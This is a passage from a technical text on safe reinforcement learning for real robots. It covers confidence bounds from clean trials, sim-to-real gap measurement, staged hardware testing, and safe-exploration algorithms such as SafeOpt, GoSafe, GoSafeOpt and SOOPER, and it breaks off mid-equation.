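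## Checking a starting point before and during its first runs on hardware

A starting point from expert knowledge or a simulator relies on predictions about how the real robot will behave, and engineers can test those predictions in stages. A failure in the first stage wastes some computing time, but a failure in the last could break the robot.

| Stage | What engineers run | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
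| Simulation | Hundreds of random scenarios, partly on simulators that training did not use | Physics that every simulator lacks |
| Laboratory | Realistic but controlled surroundings, with a backup policy ready to take over | Conditions that occur only outside the laboratory |
| Restrained hardware runs | The real robot on a tether or behind barriers, at low speed, for a few seconds | Failures that need full speed, full load or more time |
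| Full runs | The real task, with stop rules fixed beforehand | Violations too rare to appear in so few trials |

If the policy fails at any stage, the engineers change it and return to simulation, because the earlier results describe a different policy.

### What clean trials prove

Suppose a policy violates a constraint in a fraction $p$ of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean trials, an engineer can reject, at 95% confidence, every $p$ that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

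$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

This formula gives the bounds quoted earlier for SafeAPT's 120 strikes. SPiDR's walking policy did not fall in ten real trials, which is consistent with a fall rate of up to 26%.

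A policy with a true violation rate of 5% completes 59 trials without a violation about one time in twenty, so testing several policies and keeping whichever passes weakens the evidence. With ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Engineers can plan to allow one violation, but they then need 93 trials instead of 59 to support the same 5% bound.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Twenty runs from the same position on the same floor may provide little more evidence than one. The bound applies to each trial separately, so the chance of at least one violation in a long series is higher.

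Engineers can learn more from the same trials if they record each trial's safety margin as well as whether it was clean. If the smallest margin in 59 trials is 12 cm, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of future trials will have a margin below 12 cm. This helps engineers who plan to use SafeOpt, which needs to start with a comfortable margin.

### Statistical verification in simulation

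After 10,000 clean trials in a simulator, the upper bound falls to 0.03%, but it is a bound on the simulated violation rate. The real rate is

$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}} + (p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{sim}}),$$

and more simulation reduces only the uncertainty about the first term. The joint controller with a gain of 40, for example, would pass every trial in the simulator without delay and still be unstable on the robot.

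Simulated tests are still a cheap way to find policies that fail even in the simulator. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use them during training, in a curriculum that gradually widens the range of starting states:

1. Use a linear model of the robot to compute a linear controller and an ellipsoid of starting states. If the model is correct, the controller keeps the robot within its limits from anywhere in the ellipsoid.
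2. Train a neural network on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state from the ellipsoid and a sequence of disturbances. The training method, an *evolution strategy*, tries many random changes to the network's parameters and moves them towards the changes that worked better.
3. Test the network on new random scenarios. If it violates a limit or performs worse than promised, add those scenarios to the training set and train again.
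4. Once a test finds no failures, stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat. If no policy passes for the larger ellipsoid, return to the last one that did and stop stretching along that axis.

A pass means, with 99% confidence, that the policy fails in at most 1% of the simulated scenarios. By the formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, this takes 459 scenarios without a failure. But the procedure may repeat the test many times, and each test of an inadequate policy adds a small chance of wrongly passing it.

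The final region was 6.14 times as large as the linear controller's ellipsoid for a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole) and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. These appear to be ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximize. If so, both correspond to stretching each axis by about 57% on average, because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. In the enlarged regions, four reinforcement-learning policies trained with domain randomization violated constraints in 7 to 20% of cart-pole scenarios and 15 to 54% of quadrotor scenarios.

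Curcio and colleagues then compared the verified policies with the linear controller on hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at the robot. They released the cart 10, 20 and 28 cm off target, with a limit of 35 cm. A policy trained with noise in its observations and actions settled in 58 to 86 control steps, or less than two seconds, while the linear controller took more than 900 steps in five of the six conditions. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. The same noise-trained approach gave the lowest average tracking error there, and the linear controller failed with the fan on. The team does not report how many times it repeated the hardware runs, so the results support a claim of better control but not a bound on the real violation rate.

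Policies from the first stage of the curriculum had passed the same statistical test for the smaller region, but the cart-pole policy trained without noise still failed to stabilize the system. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, and one crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. It may well help, but the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the region's size.

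### A laboratory stage between simulation and deployment

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) add a "Lab" stage between initial training and deployment for robots that navigate indoors by camera. They first train the robot in a wide variety of simulated rooms, where collisions do not matter. In the Lab stage, they fine-tune it in rooms similar to the intended ones, while trying to avoid collisions, and calculate a guarantee for new rooms.

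The robot has two policies. The performance policy heads for the goal, and the backup policy keeps away from obstacles. The backup policy is based on *reachability analysis*, a way to calculate whether the robot can still avoid failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Let $m(s)$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle in state $s$. With the signs reversed from the original so that positive values are safe, the value of action $a$ is

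$$V(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,m(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{m(s),\ \max_{a'} V(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. At $\gamma = 1$, $V$ is the smallest distance to an obstacle along the robot's future path if it takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as it can. Suppose the robot is 0.8 m from a wall but will come within 0.05 m of it even with the best braking. At $\gamma = 1$ the value is 0.05 m. At $\gamma = 0.8$, with the same value of 0.05 m for the next state, it is 0.2 m, which makes the action look much safer than it is. Training therefore starts at 0.8, where nearby dangers count most, and gradually raises $\gamma$ towards 1.

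Before each action, the software calculates $V$ for the performance policy's choice. If $V$ is below a threshold, the backup policy acts instead. In simulations of realistic rooms, thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave success rates of 67.8%, 78.6% and 76.2%. With the highest threshold, the backup policy sometimes steered the robot away from its goal and into a tight space it could not escape.

Because $V$ measures distance, the backup policy can learn from near misses, whereas two earlier methods learned only from whether a collision occurred. Hsu and colleagues report 4 to 77% fewer violations during Lab training than with earlier methods, depending on the setting. Violations still occurred, so a physical laboratory would need padding and low speeds as well as the backup policy.

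The guarantee comes from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds how much worse a learned policy can perform in new environments than in those used for training. It applies to a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one for each episode. Let $P_0$ be the distribution after simulation and $P$ the distribution after Lab training in $N$ environments. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of those environments,

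$$R_{\text{new}}(P) \;\geq\; R_{\text{Lab}}(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $R$ is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an episode with a collision scores 0. The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far Lab training moved the distribution.

With $\delta = 0.01$ and no change from $P_0$, the bound subtracts 0.07 for 1,000 environments, 0.20 for 100 and 0.34 for 30. Few laboratories can set up hundreds of different rooms, and Hsu and colleagues simulated the Lab stage too.

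That choice matters because the theorem requires the Lab environments and the real ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. If the simulated rooms differ from real rooms in lighting, floor friction or the robot's response to commands, the guarantee does not account for the difference. $P_0$ also must not depend on the Lab environments. Even when these conditions hold, the bound is an average over rooms and policies, so a particular room could still be dangerous every time.

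The project page lists guaranteed success and safety rates of 70 to 90%. For the realistic rooms, the paper gives 78.6% as both the guaranteed and the measured success rate, but it also states that every measured rate exceeded its guarantee, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong. A guarantee of 80% safety allows a collision in one run out of five. Such guarantees are useful for comparing navigation policies but are weak evidence that a starting point is safe.

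On hardware, a four-legged robot navigated ten real indoor spaces three times each, using different policies from the distribution. Hsu and colleagues report that the robot was safer and more successful than with the alternatives they tested, and that the results agreed with the guarantees. Even 30 runs without a violation would have left an upper bound of 9.5% on the violation rate. Counting the ten spaces instead of the runs, as with SafeAPT's experiments, raises the bound to 26%.

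Reachability methods can also fail when the robot does not behave as the analysis assumes. In a study before its hardware tests, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) found that rare violations of the assumptions led to occasional collisions. In the hardware tests, a quadruped completed a course with poles and a slope under two walking controllers, one model-based and one learned.

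### Converting a measured gap into a hardware claim

Engineers can measure how wrong the simulator is instead of assuming it. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames measured this error for a quadruped and for the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. They used the same simple model for both, in which a robot moves forwards and turns at separately commanded speeds.

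For each measurement, the robot went to a random position and received a random command. The team compared its state one model step later with the model's prediction. The estimated gap is the largest error in $N$ measurements,

$$\Lambda_N = \max_{i \leq N}\big\|x_i^{\text{real}} - x_i^{\text{model}}\big\|.$$

The zero-violation formula also applies here. With confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, a new error from the same distribution exceeds $\Lambda_N$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. At 95% confidence, the Robotarium's 600 measurements therefore bound the error on at least 99.5% of steps, and the quadruped's 100 measurements bound it on at least 97%.

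The team then added a random disturbance of up to $\Lambda_N$ to every simulation step and tested controllers under it. They tried at least ten sets of controllers per robot and kept sets whose results in 300 random simulated runs implied a success rate of at least 99%, again at 95% confidence. On hardware, all 40 further runs on the Robotarium and all ten on the quadruped reached their goals without a collision. Taken alone, these runs put an upper bound of 7.2% on the Robotarium's failure rate and 26% on the quadruped's.

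The method therefore needs only a few hundred short measurements, but its claim about hardware is weaker than the 99% figure implies. The gap bound applies to single steps, and a simulated run could last 200 steps. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, 63% of such runs would contain at least one step that did. At 3%, almost all would. A step that exceeds the gap may not cause a collision, but the simulation did not test runs containing one. To keep the chance of exceeding the gap during a 200-step run to 1%, engineers could limit it to 0.005% per step, which would take about 60,000 measurements to check. They could instead record the largest error in each complete run, but they would then need 299 runs on hardware, as many as for testing the policy directly. This could still be worthwhile, because the robot can make those runs on an empty floor.

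Errors that always point the same way are another problem. If the real robot drifts 2 cm to the left at each step, it is 2 m off course after 100 steps. Independent errors of 2 cm to the left or right would typically leave it about 20 cm off course. Both kinds stay within the same per-step bound, but Akella and colleagues simulated only random disturbances. Testing against the worst sequence of disturbances would cover a steady drift, but would be more cautious.

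Measurements of the gap between simulation and hardware must cover the conditions in which the robot will later be used. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found different gaps in different environments, so engineers would have to measure again if the floor changed. They also need a controller that can already move the robot safely while they measure. The quadruped in that study had a ready-made walking controller, but a team with a new robot would have to develop one first.

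### The first runs on hardware

The first hardware runs should limit the damage from a failure. At a quarter of its normal speed, a robot has one sixteenth of its normal kinetic energy and braking distance. Barriers can keep people out of reach, and a tether can catch a walking robot if it falls.

These precautions also change the robot's behaviour. A tight tether carries part of the weight and damps oscillations, so engineers should leave it slack and check its tension. Slow movements may hide a delay or keep a motor from reaching its limit. Some robots cannot reduce their effort much. A drone, for example, needs thrust nearly equal to its weight to hover.

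It therefore makes sense to remove restraints gradually and compare each measured margin with the simulator's prediction. Suppose a drone's rotation limit is 0.5 rad/s, and its peak rotation is 0.10 at a quarter of full speed, 0.20 at half and 0.35 at three quarters. Every run stays within the limit, but the increases are growing. If the next increase is 0.20, the peak will be 0.55 at full speed, which exceeds the limit.

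Before the full runs, engineers should write down how many trials they will make, what counts as a violation and when they will stop. Some rules apply during a run. For example, a rule may trigger a stop while the robot still has enough distance to brake. Cutting the power would crash a drone or a balancing robot, so engineers also have to specify a safe action, such as landing or sitting down. Other rules apply between runs. For example, the series may end after the first violation or after two trials with unexpectedly small margins.

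Setting the rules in advance prevents engineers from explaining away a failure or running more trials until the record looks good. A policy with a 5% violation rate will eventually produce 59 clean trials in a row, after about 390 trials on average, so a streak of that length doesn't show that a policy is safe if the engineers leave out the failures before it.

Once the policy is running, engineers can use its data to help judge later candidates before the robot tries them, as the section on simulator errors in reinforcement learning explains.

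### If testing already takes the risk

One can object that this procedure defeats its own purpose. The robot needs a safe policy because unsafe trials are unacceptable, yet the engineers run a policy without knowing whether it is safe in order to find out. If the policy's violation rate is 5%, a test with a 95% chance of exposing that rate also has a 95% chance of causing a violation, because the test detects the problem only when a violation occurs.

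Restraints largely resolve this objection for hazards that they make harmless. If a tether catches the robot, a fall delays the team by a few minutes and teaches them something. Simulation and laboratory tests also help by rejecting bad policies before they reach the hardware. But restrained tests only measure the violation rate of a restrained robot, so the risk of the first unrestrained run remains unmeasured.

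Short runs also reduce the risk. If failures were equally likely at every moment, 590 one-second runs would provide as much evidence as 59 ten-second runs, with less time for each failure to develop. But many failures become more likely the longer a run lasts, because a motor heats up, position errors accumulate, or the robot reaches a state that no short run contains. Kim and colleagues describe manipulation tasks in which an early mistake stays hidden until the robot touches a later object. Engineers therefore have to lengthen the runs as well as increase the speed.

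Even a good test record is not enough evidence of safety when a failure could injure someone. Showing that such failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without one. Engineers have to make these failures physically impossible or harmless, for instance with a barrier or a motor too weak to cause injury, and use the trials to study less serious failures.

### Signs of a pass for the wrong reason

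A policy can pass every check without being a good starting point. Several warning signs are visible in the test records:

- **The robot barely attempted the task.** Standing still avoids most collisions. Hsu and colleagues count unfinished runs separately from collisions, and Curcio and colleagues require a minimum performance in the same test as safety.
- **The backup policy did most of the work.** If it controlled 40% of the steps, the clean record belongs to the combination. The performance policy could still be dangerous alone. The same applies to runs that an emergency stop cut short.
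- **The tether was tight or the motors were at their caps.** The policy may depend on support or limits that will disappear in the full runs.
- **The trials were nearly identical.** If the paths almost coincide, the number of independent trials is much smaller than the number of runs.
- **The sensor could have missed a violation.** A drone's rotation can peak between two slow readings, and a tracking system can lose the robot during the very movement that matters. Engineers can check this by creating a harmless violation on purpose and confirming that the software records it.
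- **The margins shrank from trial to trial.** A warming motor or a draining battery can produce this pattern, and the next clean trial may be the last.
- **The measured margins disagreed with the simulation, even in the safe direction.** If the simulator predicted 10 cm of clearance and the robot kept 40 cm, the simulator is wrong about something, and its clean trials are weaker evidence for conditions that the robot has not yet met.

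## Why safe starting points often perform poorly

A starting point can pass all of these checks and still be slow, clumsy or imprecise. It may be too cautious for the robot, or tuned in training to a simulator that responds differently. Either problem is visible in the first trial. Other problems appear only once learning begins. The safety margin may be too small for the algorithm to certify any neighbouring settings as safe, or the best settings may lie in a safe region separate from the one containing the starting point.

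| Cause | What engineers see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Caution toward conditions this robot does not have | Slow in the simulator as well as on the robot, with large margins in both | Measure the delay, friction and load, then repeat the design with those values |
| Objective tuned to the simulator's dynamics | Good in the simulator, worse on the robot from the first episode | Give both the same commands and compare the rewards |
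| Too little margin to expand from | The safe set hardly grows beyond the start | Repeat the starting trial and see whether lower uncertainty lets the set grow |
| Best settings in a separate safe region | The safe set grew and then stopped, with little uncertainty left and no further gain in reward | Try a safe setting from another source, or search further away with a backup controller ready |

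Several of these causes can affect a robot at once, so fixing one may reveal another.

### Caution the robot does not need

In the earlier delay example, allowing for a delay longer than the real one made the joint ten times slower. Caution can also reduce a robot arm's performance. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) tuned how stiffly a Franka arm holds to its path, starting at 0.6 times the manufacturer's reference stiffness in all three directions. The best controller it found used 1.2 times the reference stiffness in the two directions of the path, and it followed the path better than the manufacturer's setting.

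The controller acts like a spring, so doubling its stiffness halves the deviation caused by a constant disturbing force. The search range ended at 1.2, so the best value may have been higher.

A factory setting presumably has to suit many tools and tasks, whereas this arm had one path to follow. The extra softness was unnecessary only under those conditions. It could matter again if someone fitted a different tool or put a hand in the arm's way, so engineers should find out why the softness was there before they remove it.

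### An objective tuned to the simulator's dynamics

A policy can also perform poorly because it does exactly what worked in the simulator. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that succeeded in simulation but did worse on hardware, using more than 100 training runs on three robots.

A Franka arm that had to pick up a cube using camera images found the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it, mainly because the simulator did not reproduce the contact between gripper and cube or the look of real images. After about ten minutes of training on the robot, it almost always succeeded. A small race car that had to park at a goal often overshot because its tyres slid in ways the simulator modelled poorly. After 20 trials, it reached the goal faster and more precisely. Wendl and colleagues' race car, described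 earlier, also improved greatly on its starting policy.

The team checked whether its training algorithm was to blame by testing policies trained with PPO, a common alternative. Those policies also started well below the level that further training reached. People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe, so the runs provide evidence about performance but not about safe learning.

Further training can also make a policy worse. The algorithm in these experiments uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the future reward from each action. The critic was also trained in the simulator. If it overestimates an action on the real robot, the policy chooses that action more often and reaches states where the critic's estimates are even less reliable. The team calls this a "downward spiral".

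The remedy is to let the critic catch up before changing the policy. If $e$ is the critic's initial error and each critic update shrinks it to at most a fraction $q$, then after $M$ updates the resulting error in the policy's next step is at most

$$\beta_\pi\, C\, q^M\, \|e\|,$$

where $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's learning rate and $C$ measures how strongly the critic influences the policy. With an illustrative $q$ of 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. On all three robots, training failed to improve the policy when both networks changed at every step and had the same learning rate. It succeeded with 20 critic updates per policy update and a lower learning rate for the policy.

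The timing of poor performance therefore helps identify its cause. If the robot does badly in its first episode, before any update, the problem is the starting policy. If it starts well and then deteriorates, engineers should check the learning algorithm.

### Tuning a legged robot

The same mismatch affects controllers that calculate their commands from a model while the robot moves. Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, worked with a Unitree Go1 whose controller computes the joint torques $\tau^*$ that should produce the desired motion. On the real robot these torques were not enough, largely because the model left out joint friction and the behaviour of the motors. The controller therefore adds a correction,

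$$\tau = \tau^* + k_p(x^* - x) + k_d(\dot{x}^* - \dot{x}),$$

where $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the measured joint angles and speeds, and the asterisks mark their desired values. The team tuned the gains $k_p$ and $k_d$, which came to six parameters. A trial was safe if the error in the joint angles and speeds stayed below a threshold throughout.

Learning began with roughly hand-tuned gains that were safe but performed poorly. The team tuned a trot first and then a crawl, and reports good gains for both after 50 learning steps. It repeated the experiment with three random seeds and saw no safety violations. The tuned controller tracked the desired joint angles much more closely, though the paper shows this only in plots. In simulation, an algorithm without safety constraints broke the safety limit in 4.7% of its trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl.

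Good parameters for one kind of motion can be a weak start for another. The best gains for the trot, for example, performed poorly when the robot crawled. To reuse data across gaits, the algorithm included five properties of the gait as inputs to its Gaussian process, such as the share of each stride that a foot spends on the ground. Data from the trot helped the algorithm tune the crawl, and the model also produced reasonably good gains for two gaits that the robot had never used.

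The starting gains performed poorly and were also less robust to disturbances than the tuned ones, although they were safe under the conditions of the learning trials. When the team pushed the robot or put socks on its feet to make them slip, it tended to crash with the starting gains and recovered with the tuned ones.

### Policies that need no further learning

Starting policies do not always perform poorly. As and colleagues deliberately weakened the starting policy for the main experiment on their own Go1 by cutting the range of forward speeds in simulation to a third of the usual one. In a separate test, they trained a policy with the full range in 8,192 randomized simulators, and it worked well on the real robot without further learning. A policy trained in only 128 randomized simulators earned a similar reward in simulation, but on the real robot it was less stable and earned a much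 lower reward.

Older evidence also comes from studies of legged robots. Widmer and colleagues cite several, including *RL + Model-based Control* (2023), that added modelled or learned motor behaviour to the simulator and then ran the trained policies effectively on hardware. Caution doesn't always reduce performance much, as SPiDR's results on the race car showed.

These successes depend on the task and the training. The simulator has to capture the physics that matter, which is easier for walking than for grasping or interpreting camera images. The policy also needs training over a wide range of conditions. For example, training at high speeds seems to help a walking robot keep its balance at lower speeds.

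Even then, a policy that works well may not work as well as possible, since the test with 8,192 simulators did not compare the policy with a version that continued to learn. Walking well also does not show that a policy is safe. In the SPiDR trials, ordinary domain randomization exceeded the cost budget on the same model of robot.

### Too little margin to expand from

A controller that performs badly is only a temporary problem if the algorithm can move away from it. As the earlier calculations showed, a thin margin may prevent the algorithm from doing so, and the robot will then continue to perform badly.

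A usable margin can let an algorithm improve on a safe starting point. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tuned two gains on a *Furuta pendulum*, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged to its end. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its centre position and the pole within 45 degrees of upright. Starting from a single safe pair of gains, (0.23, 0.40), the algorithm enlarged the safe set over 20 trials. The pole oscillated much less with the final gains, and the measured margins stayed positive throughout.

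The algorithm estimates uncertainty by generating many random functions that fit the measurements and taking the highest and lowest values at each setting. Unlike SafeOpt, it needs no bound on the function's norm. But its theoretical guarantee is loose because, as configured, it allows up to a 10% chance at each trial that the bounds are wrong. The experiment also had only one starting point, so isolating the effect of the margin would require repeating it from a start closer to the limit.

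Gentler gains may perform worse at first but leave a larger margin, and so more room to learn. When engineers can choose among several safe settings, the one with the highest initial reward may therefore be the wrong choice.

### Why SafeOpt cannot cross between safe regions

The safe settings may also fall into separate regions. Suppose a walking robot's frame resonates at two steps per second. One or three steps per second could be safe, while two would shake the robot until something broke. If three is the best rate and learning starts at one, the algorithm has to get past the dangerous rates in between.

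SafeOpt cannot do this. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are safe settings and an unsafe setting $b$ lies on the straight line between them. The margin at $b$ is negative, and the margin cannot change faster than the slope bound $L$, so

$$g(a) \leq g(b) + L\|a-b\| < L\|a-b\| < L\|a-c\|.$$

To certify $c$ from $a$, the algorithm needs a lower bound on $g(a)$ of at least $L\|a-c\|$. The true value of $g(a)$ is smaller than that, so no correct lower bound can be large enough, even if the unsafe gap is very narrow. The algorithm could reach $c$ in a series of small steps only if the safe region extends around the gap.

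Sukhija and colleagues prove that if SafeOpt cannot reach the best setting from its initial safe set, S0, it will never find it, however many trials it runs. They also found an example in a simulated arm that had to reach a target position. They tested a grid of values for two weights in the arm's LQR cost, which would have been too dangerous on hardware, and found two separate safe regions. In 20 runs of 200 trials each, SafeOpt did not significantly improve on its starting controller. That controller was already close to the best in its region, but the other region contained better ones.

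### GoSafe's three stages

Baumann and colleagues designed GoSafe to reach such regions. SafeOpt treats a trial as something that nobody can interrupt, so it has to know beforehand that the whole trial will be safe. A real trial takes time, and software can watch the robot and switch controllers before it reaches a limit. GoSafe uses this possibility in three stages:

1. Search near the start. The algorithm runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state until it has explored the surrounding safe region.
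2. Learn where known controllers can recover. The robot starts from other states, such as a pole that already leans, and the algorithm learns which controllers keep it safe from there.
3. Try distant parameters. The robot runs a controller that nobody has certified. If it reaches the boundary of the states from which recovery is known to be possible, a backup controller takes over.

The second stage extends SafeOpt's slope test to the robot's state. If controller $a$ is safe from state $x$ with a lower bound of $\ell_n(a,x)$ on its margin, the algorithm certifies controller $a'$ from state $x'$ when

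$$\ell_n(a,x) - L_a\|a-a'\| - L_x\big(\|x-x'\| + \mu\big) \geq 0.$$

$L_a$ and $L_x$ limit how fast the margin can change with the parameters and the state, and $\mu$ accounts for the spacing of the grid on which the algorithm stores states. For example, with a lower bound of 0.5, $L_x = 2$ and $\mu = 0.01$, the algorithm certifies the same controller from every state within a distance of 0.24.

This stage alone sometimes finds a connection between two groups of parameters that look separate when trials begin from the usual starting state, because the algorithm can now vary the state as well. Its main purpose, however, is to prepare for the third stage by building a large set of recoverable states. Without that set, the software would have to interrupt almost every distant trial within moments.

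If a distant trial finishes without intervention, the algorithm adds its parameters to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore around them. If the backup takes over, the algorithm adds the parameters to a list of interrupted trials. The interrupted controller may still have been safe, so the algorithm removes its parameters from the list if it later learns to recover from the state where the trial ended.

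GoSafe's safety guarantee has the same form as SafeOpt's, but its guarantee of finding the best controller is weaker than the word "global" suggests. The best controller might briefly swing the robot through states from which no known backup can recover. GoSafe would interrupt that controller every time and never learn that it was safe.

### The pendulum experiment

Baumann and colleagues reported hardware trials in 2021, also on a Furuta pendulum. They tuned the gains on the pole angle and the arm angle, and both angles had to stay within 90 degrees. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt, GoSafe used 100 trials to learn which states it could recover from. It then tried distant gains. Most of these trials ended early, with the backup controller balancing the pole, but one eventually succeeded and revealed a second safe region.

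| Method | Best controller found | Failures in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Best in the initial region | None |
| GoSafe | Slightly better than SafeOpt's | None |
| Expected improvement with constraints | About as good as GoSafe's | 10 and 7 |

The last method in the table avoids settings it predicts are unsafe but does not rule them out. It found its best controllers after only 28 and 18 trials. The team had given it a smoother model to speed up its search, so GoSafe's caution is only part of the reason GoSafe was slower. Baumann and colleagues point out that this many failures would severely damage a more fragile robot.

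GoSafe's gain over SafeOpt was modest and took more than 100 additional trials. For this pendulum, an engineer might reasonably have stopped after the first 20 trials. The experiment is more valuable as a demonstration that a robot can find a separate safe region without dropping the pole. The improvement from controllers in such a region depends on the robot, and nobody knows how large it will be before the search.

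### What GoSafeOpt changes

GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical for most robots because it searches a grid of possible states. With ten values per state variable, three variables give 1,000 states and six give a million, even before the algorithm combines them with controllers. Sukhija and colleagues note that more than three state variables is challenging, and a robot arm has six even if its state includes only the position and velocity of its hand.

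GoSafeOpt gets its backup controllers from trials that the robot makes anyway. Suppose controller $a$ completes a safe run that passes through state $x$. If the state contains everything that determines the robot's future, the same controller will be safe from $x$, however the robot got there. Every measured state in a safe run therefore has a backup controller. A ten-second run with 100 measurements per second provides 1,000 such states, and the robot never has to start from an unusual position.

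The algorithm then needs only two stages, a local search like SafeOpt's and a global search with a backup ready. During a global trial, the software lets the new controller continue while at least one stored pair of controller $a_s$ and state $x_s$ satisfies, for every constraint,

$$\ell_n(a_s) \geq L_x\big(\|x - x_s\| + \Xi\big).$$

Here $\Xi$ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If no stored pair passes, the software switches to the backup with the largest estimated margin from the current state.

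Suppose safety is measured by distance from a wall, only the arm's position matters, and $L_x$ is 1. In a stored run, the arm stayed at least 10 cm from the wall, and it moves at up to 0.5 m/s. With 100 measurements per second, the arm can move 0.5 cm between measurements ($\Xi$), so the new controller may take it up to 9.5 cm from a stored position. With 10 measurements per second, $\Xi$ grows to 5 cm and the permitted distance falls to 5 cm.

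In the simulated task where SafeOpt got stuck, GoSafeOpt crossed to the other region and came within 0.007 of the best reward on the grid. About 99.9% of its trials were safe, and the few failures happened during the local search. In a second simulated task, where the arm had to follow a path, GoSafeOpt had no failures in 20 runs. The constrained method from the pendulum experiment performed about as well but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

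The real arm had to follow a path near a wall. The team made three 50-trial runs with GoSafeOpt and three with a variant of SafeOpt for larger search spaces. Neither method caused a violation, and GoSafeOpt found considerably better controllers, including the stiff one described earlier. In at least one trial, a distant controller drove the arm towards the wall and the backup turned it away. The team could not prove that the real arm had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may have jumped to good settings that the other method would have reached with more trials.

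Widmer and colleagues later used GoSafeOpt on their legged robot, which has 24 state variables, far too many for GoSafe. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents CoLSafe, which is designed to need less computation than SafeOpt, and tests it on a Franka arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The 2026 pendulum algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues again chooses only settings that it has certified beforehand.

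### Monitoring and intervening in time

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt need less knowledge about a controller's safety because they can stop the controller. This works only if the software detects the danger while a backup can still prevent a violation.

GoSafe's theory assumes continuous monitoring. On the pendulum, measurements arrived 50 times a second, so the team switched to the backup early to leave some margin. GoSafeOpt accounts for the interval between measurements through $\Xi$, but engineers have to supply its value. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating it from a simulator, a physical model or careful runs with the starting policy. A gentle starting policy may never move the robot as fast as a bad distant controller would, so an estimate from those runs needs a large safety margin.

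The measured state also has to be complete. If a motor has warmed up since a backup controller's original run, the same position and velocity may no longer be safe. Delays cause a similar problem, because commands already sent will still affect the robot after the backup takes over. Engineers can add temperature or recent commands to the state, but the robot's state will then match a stored one less often, so the backup will interrupt more trials.

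Finally, the constraint has to apply to each moment separately, as a minimum distance from an obstacle does. A limit on accumulated cost applies to the whole run, so two controllers can each stay within it and still exceed it together. For example, if the limit is 5, the new controller has already used 4, and the backup needs another 3 to bring the robot to rest, the total is 7.

Engineers can rarely verify all these assumptions on a real robot. For the arm, the team used a simulator to find plausible ranges for the model's settings and for the distances at which the backup should take over, then adjusted most of them in safe hardware trials. Widmer and colleagues warn that wrong backup settings can make the global search unsafe or prevent it entirely.

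## Learning beyond the starting policy while keeping it as a fallback

Backup controllers such as GoSafe's do not suit a limit on accumulated cost, because the backup controller also adds to the total. Wendl and colleagues address this with SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). Before every action, the algorithm adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come. If the sum reaches the limit, the starting policy takes control.

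SOOPER keeps two policies. The *fallback* is the cautious starting policy, which comes from a simulator or recorded data and stays the same throughout training. The *learner* starts as a copy of the fallback and changes after every episode. SOOPER also trains a model that predicts the robot's next state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In practice, this model is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty is the spread of their predictions.

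Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs an episode with the learner in control and the fallback ready.
2. The algorithm refits the model to all the data collected so far.
3. It recalculates how much cost the fallback would incur from any state.
4. It trains the learner on episodes simulated with the new model.

### The switching rule

Suppose the robot is in state $s$ and the learner proposes action $a$. SOOPER estimates what would happen if the robot took this one action and the fallback controlled it from then on:

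$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\geq 0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

The sum starts from $s_0 = s$ and $a_0 = a$ and follows the model's average prediction. Each step includes the ordinary cost $c$ and a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n$. SPiDR similarly penalizes disagreement among randomized simulators, but SOOPER's networks learn from the real robot, so their disagreement can shrink as data comes in.

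At step $t$, the learner's action goes ahead only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

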